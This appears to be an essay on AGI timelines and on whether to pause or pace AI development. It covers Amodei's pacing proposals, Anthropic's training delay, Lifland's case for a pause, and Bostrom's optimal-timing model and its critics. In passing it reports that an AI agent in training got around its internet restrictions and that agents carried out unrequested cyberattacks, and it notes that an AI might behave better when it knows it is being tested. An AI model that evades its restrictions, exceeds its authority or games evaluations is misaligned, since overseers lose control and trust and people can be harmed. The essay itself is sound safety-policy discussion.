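Elmore thinks people spend far too much time on forecasts. She argues that it has been clear for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too near, so people should be working on solutions. She proposes an indefinite pause in building more advanced models until it is safe to continue. She says a pause makes sense for a wide range of arrival dates, and that a plan is too fragile to be worth pursuing if every new forecast can upset it.

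She is right about small revisions. If Ord raised his chance of arrival within five years from 20% to 25%, the hurdle for his book would rise only from 1.25 to 1.33, which would rarely change anyone's decision. Large disagreements matter more, because the hurdle for a slow project is 1.01 on Benson-Tilsen's forecast and 2.7 on Kokotajlo's. The date also affects the case for a pause, since a pause that comes decades too early gives researchers little to study. As one reader told Elmore, many of the people who will make the most important decisions don't yet expect powerful AI within ten years, and forecasts have helped get governments' attention.

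Some measures are worth having on almost any forecast, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2058. Independent inspectors inside AI companies could report accidents and check safety claims, and better security could protect AI models from theft. Legislators can also write laws that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability, so they don't have to guess the year.

Ord warns governments against picking the most convenient date because experts consider it possible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, since experts think it might not. He also warns against waiting until the date is certain. People probably won't know when AGI is coming until it is almost here, and by then only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

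Ord advises people who work on AI safety to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs governments and companies today, and to spend less time following daily AI news. He also wants them to be more open to ideas that couldn't work in the present political climate, because the climate may be very different by 2035.

### How far people can choose the date

Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In 2026 the leading companies began to slow it down. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

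That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

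Amodei proposed permanent outside evaluators in each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian countries. He doesn't want training to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference between pausing and pacing. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it.

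Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis all supported the proposal, but Donald Trump rejected it. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, a country that slows down gives its rivals the chance to win. China's leaders also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook". They had a reason to object, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China so that it couldn't use a slowdown to overtake the United States.

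Others doubt that the danger justifies slowing down at all. When Anthropic said in June that it would explore a coordinated slowdown, some sceptics saw this as a business strategy. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No accident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

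Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects are continuing, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a large setback for one company, but it hardly changes the date of AGI. On the Kokotajlo figures, AGI has a 35% chance of arriving in the four years from January 2029, or nearly 9 percentage points a year. A six-week delay across the whole industry would therefore lower the chance of AGI by January 2033 by about one percentage point, while a two-year delay would lower it by about 17.

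The delay also has to be weighed against the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. A company that moves twice as fast as before would have to stop for one year out of every two to average its old pace.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve later ones. If, hypothetically, such a model came every three months, the rule would keep the newest model out of this research about 15% of the time. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to pass a law with such a limit, as well as risk assessments, audits, permanent outside evaluators and a slower pace overall.

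A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to Zvi, OpenAI has also suggested measuring the pace of progress by tracking how well models predict text during pretraining. Without some measure of this kind, companies will disagree about whether anyone has broken a limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from building AGI depends on how carefully people build it, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. But he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

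Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that it would take many years, not just one or two, to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

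Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how fast safety research can reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% today and people want it down to 1%. Getting there in two years would require cutting the risk by 78% a year. At 10% a year, it would take about 28 years. Nobody has measured this rate, and it matters more to the length of a sensible delay than the exact date of AGI does.

### Bostrom on how long to wait

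If AGI would save lives, delaying it would also mean that some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these deaths against the danger of building superintelligence. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

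His simplest model asks whether to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing, leaving everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

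which is true for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Launching later may be better than either choice, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where

- *p₀* is the risk of launching today.
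- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk.
- *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40.
- *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
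| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace. When it is very slow, people usually gain too little from waiting, and when it is very fast, they don't have to wait long. Waits are generally short partly because, in the model, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%.

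That figure depends on a death rate that is too high for short waits. A yearly rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people is roughly 0.75% a year. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the first few years, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. With 0.75% in the formula, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 6%, and the best wait for a 20% starting risk rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in reality, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. So even on Bostrom's own moral assumptions, the case for a longer delay is stronger than in his simple model.

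Bostrom's fuller model treats the periods before and after AGI separately. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after companies have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei wants to slow down earlier because he thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. If major ideas are still missing and AGI will work quite differently from these models, Bostrom's timing is better.

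Bostrom also suggests letting tests determine the launch date. In his example, the risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, which average 50%. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. Ignoring safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20% and a second lowers it to about 12%, while a failure on the first test raises it to about 80%. A developer who follows the results can launch safe systems sooner and hold back dangerous ones. But this works only if the developer is willing to accept a bad result and the AI doesn't behave better when it knows it's being tested.

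### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

The most common criticism is that Bostrom's moral assumption settles the answer in advance. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that if only existing people count, and only AI can make them live for centuries, they should obviously gamble on AI. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view, all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He also said that governments pay little attention to people who might live in the distant future.

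That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it limits what anyone can conclude from it about policy. Most people care at least a little whether humanity survives after they die. For anyone who gives future generations full weight, extinction is a far greater loss than a few decades of delay, so even a small reduction in risk can justify waiting. An earlier analysis, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish decision-makers should accept a higher one.

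Other critics think Bostrom's arithmetic gives unacceptable results even for people alive today. He says the 97% can also stand for the share of the population that dies. By the same calculation, it would then be right to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Few people would accept this, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters.

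In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, while the young and healthy have time to wait. A vote would also have to settle the conflict between these groups.

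Several readers pointed out that death may not be the worst outcome. If AI obeyed a few powerful people, they could use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's main models don't include this outcome, and adding it would lower the acceptable risk.

Medicine could also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that waiting would then do much less harm. He thinks it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years if people were confident that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, since most people alive today could then expect to live to see AGI anyway. Research on ageing is therefore useful to people who want more time to make AI safe.

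Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm. It might push research into secret military programmes, or let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI suddenly jumps ahead when the pause ends. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause, as Anthropic is doing now, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But it can last only a few months. The pause of many years that Lifland wants would need an international agreement, and Bostrom worries that governments might never lift such a ban, or might build an oppressive system to enforce it.

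He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. This danger is greater if AGI is 40 or 50 years away. Someone who expects AGI in the 2070s can still support outside evaluators and tests now, since these would be useful whenever it arrives. But they have good reason to save a long and costly pause for when researchers know what kind of system they have to make safe.
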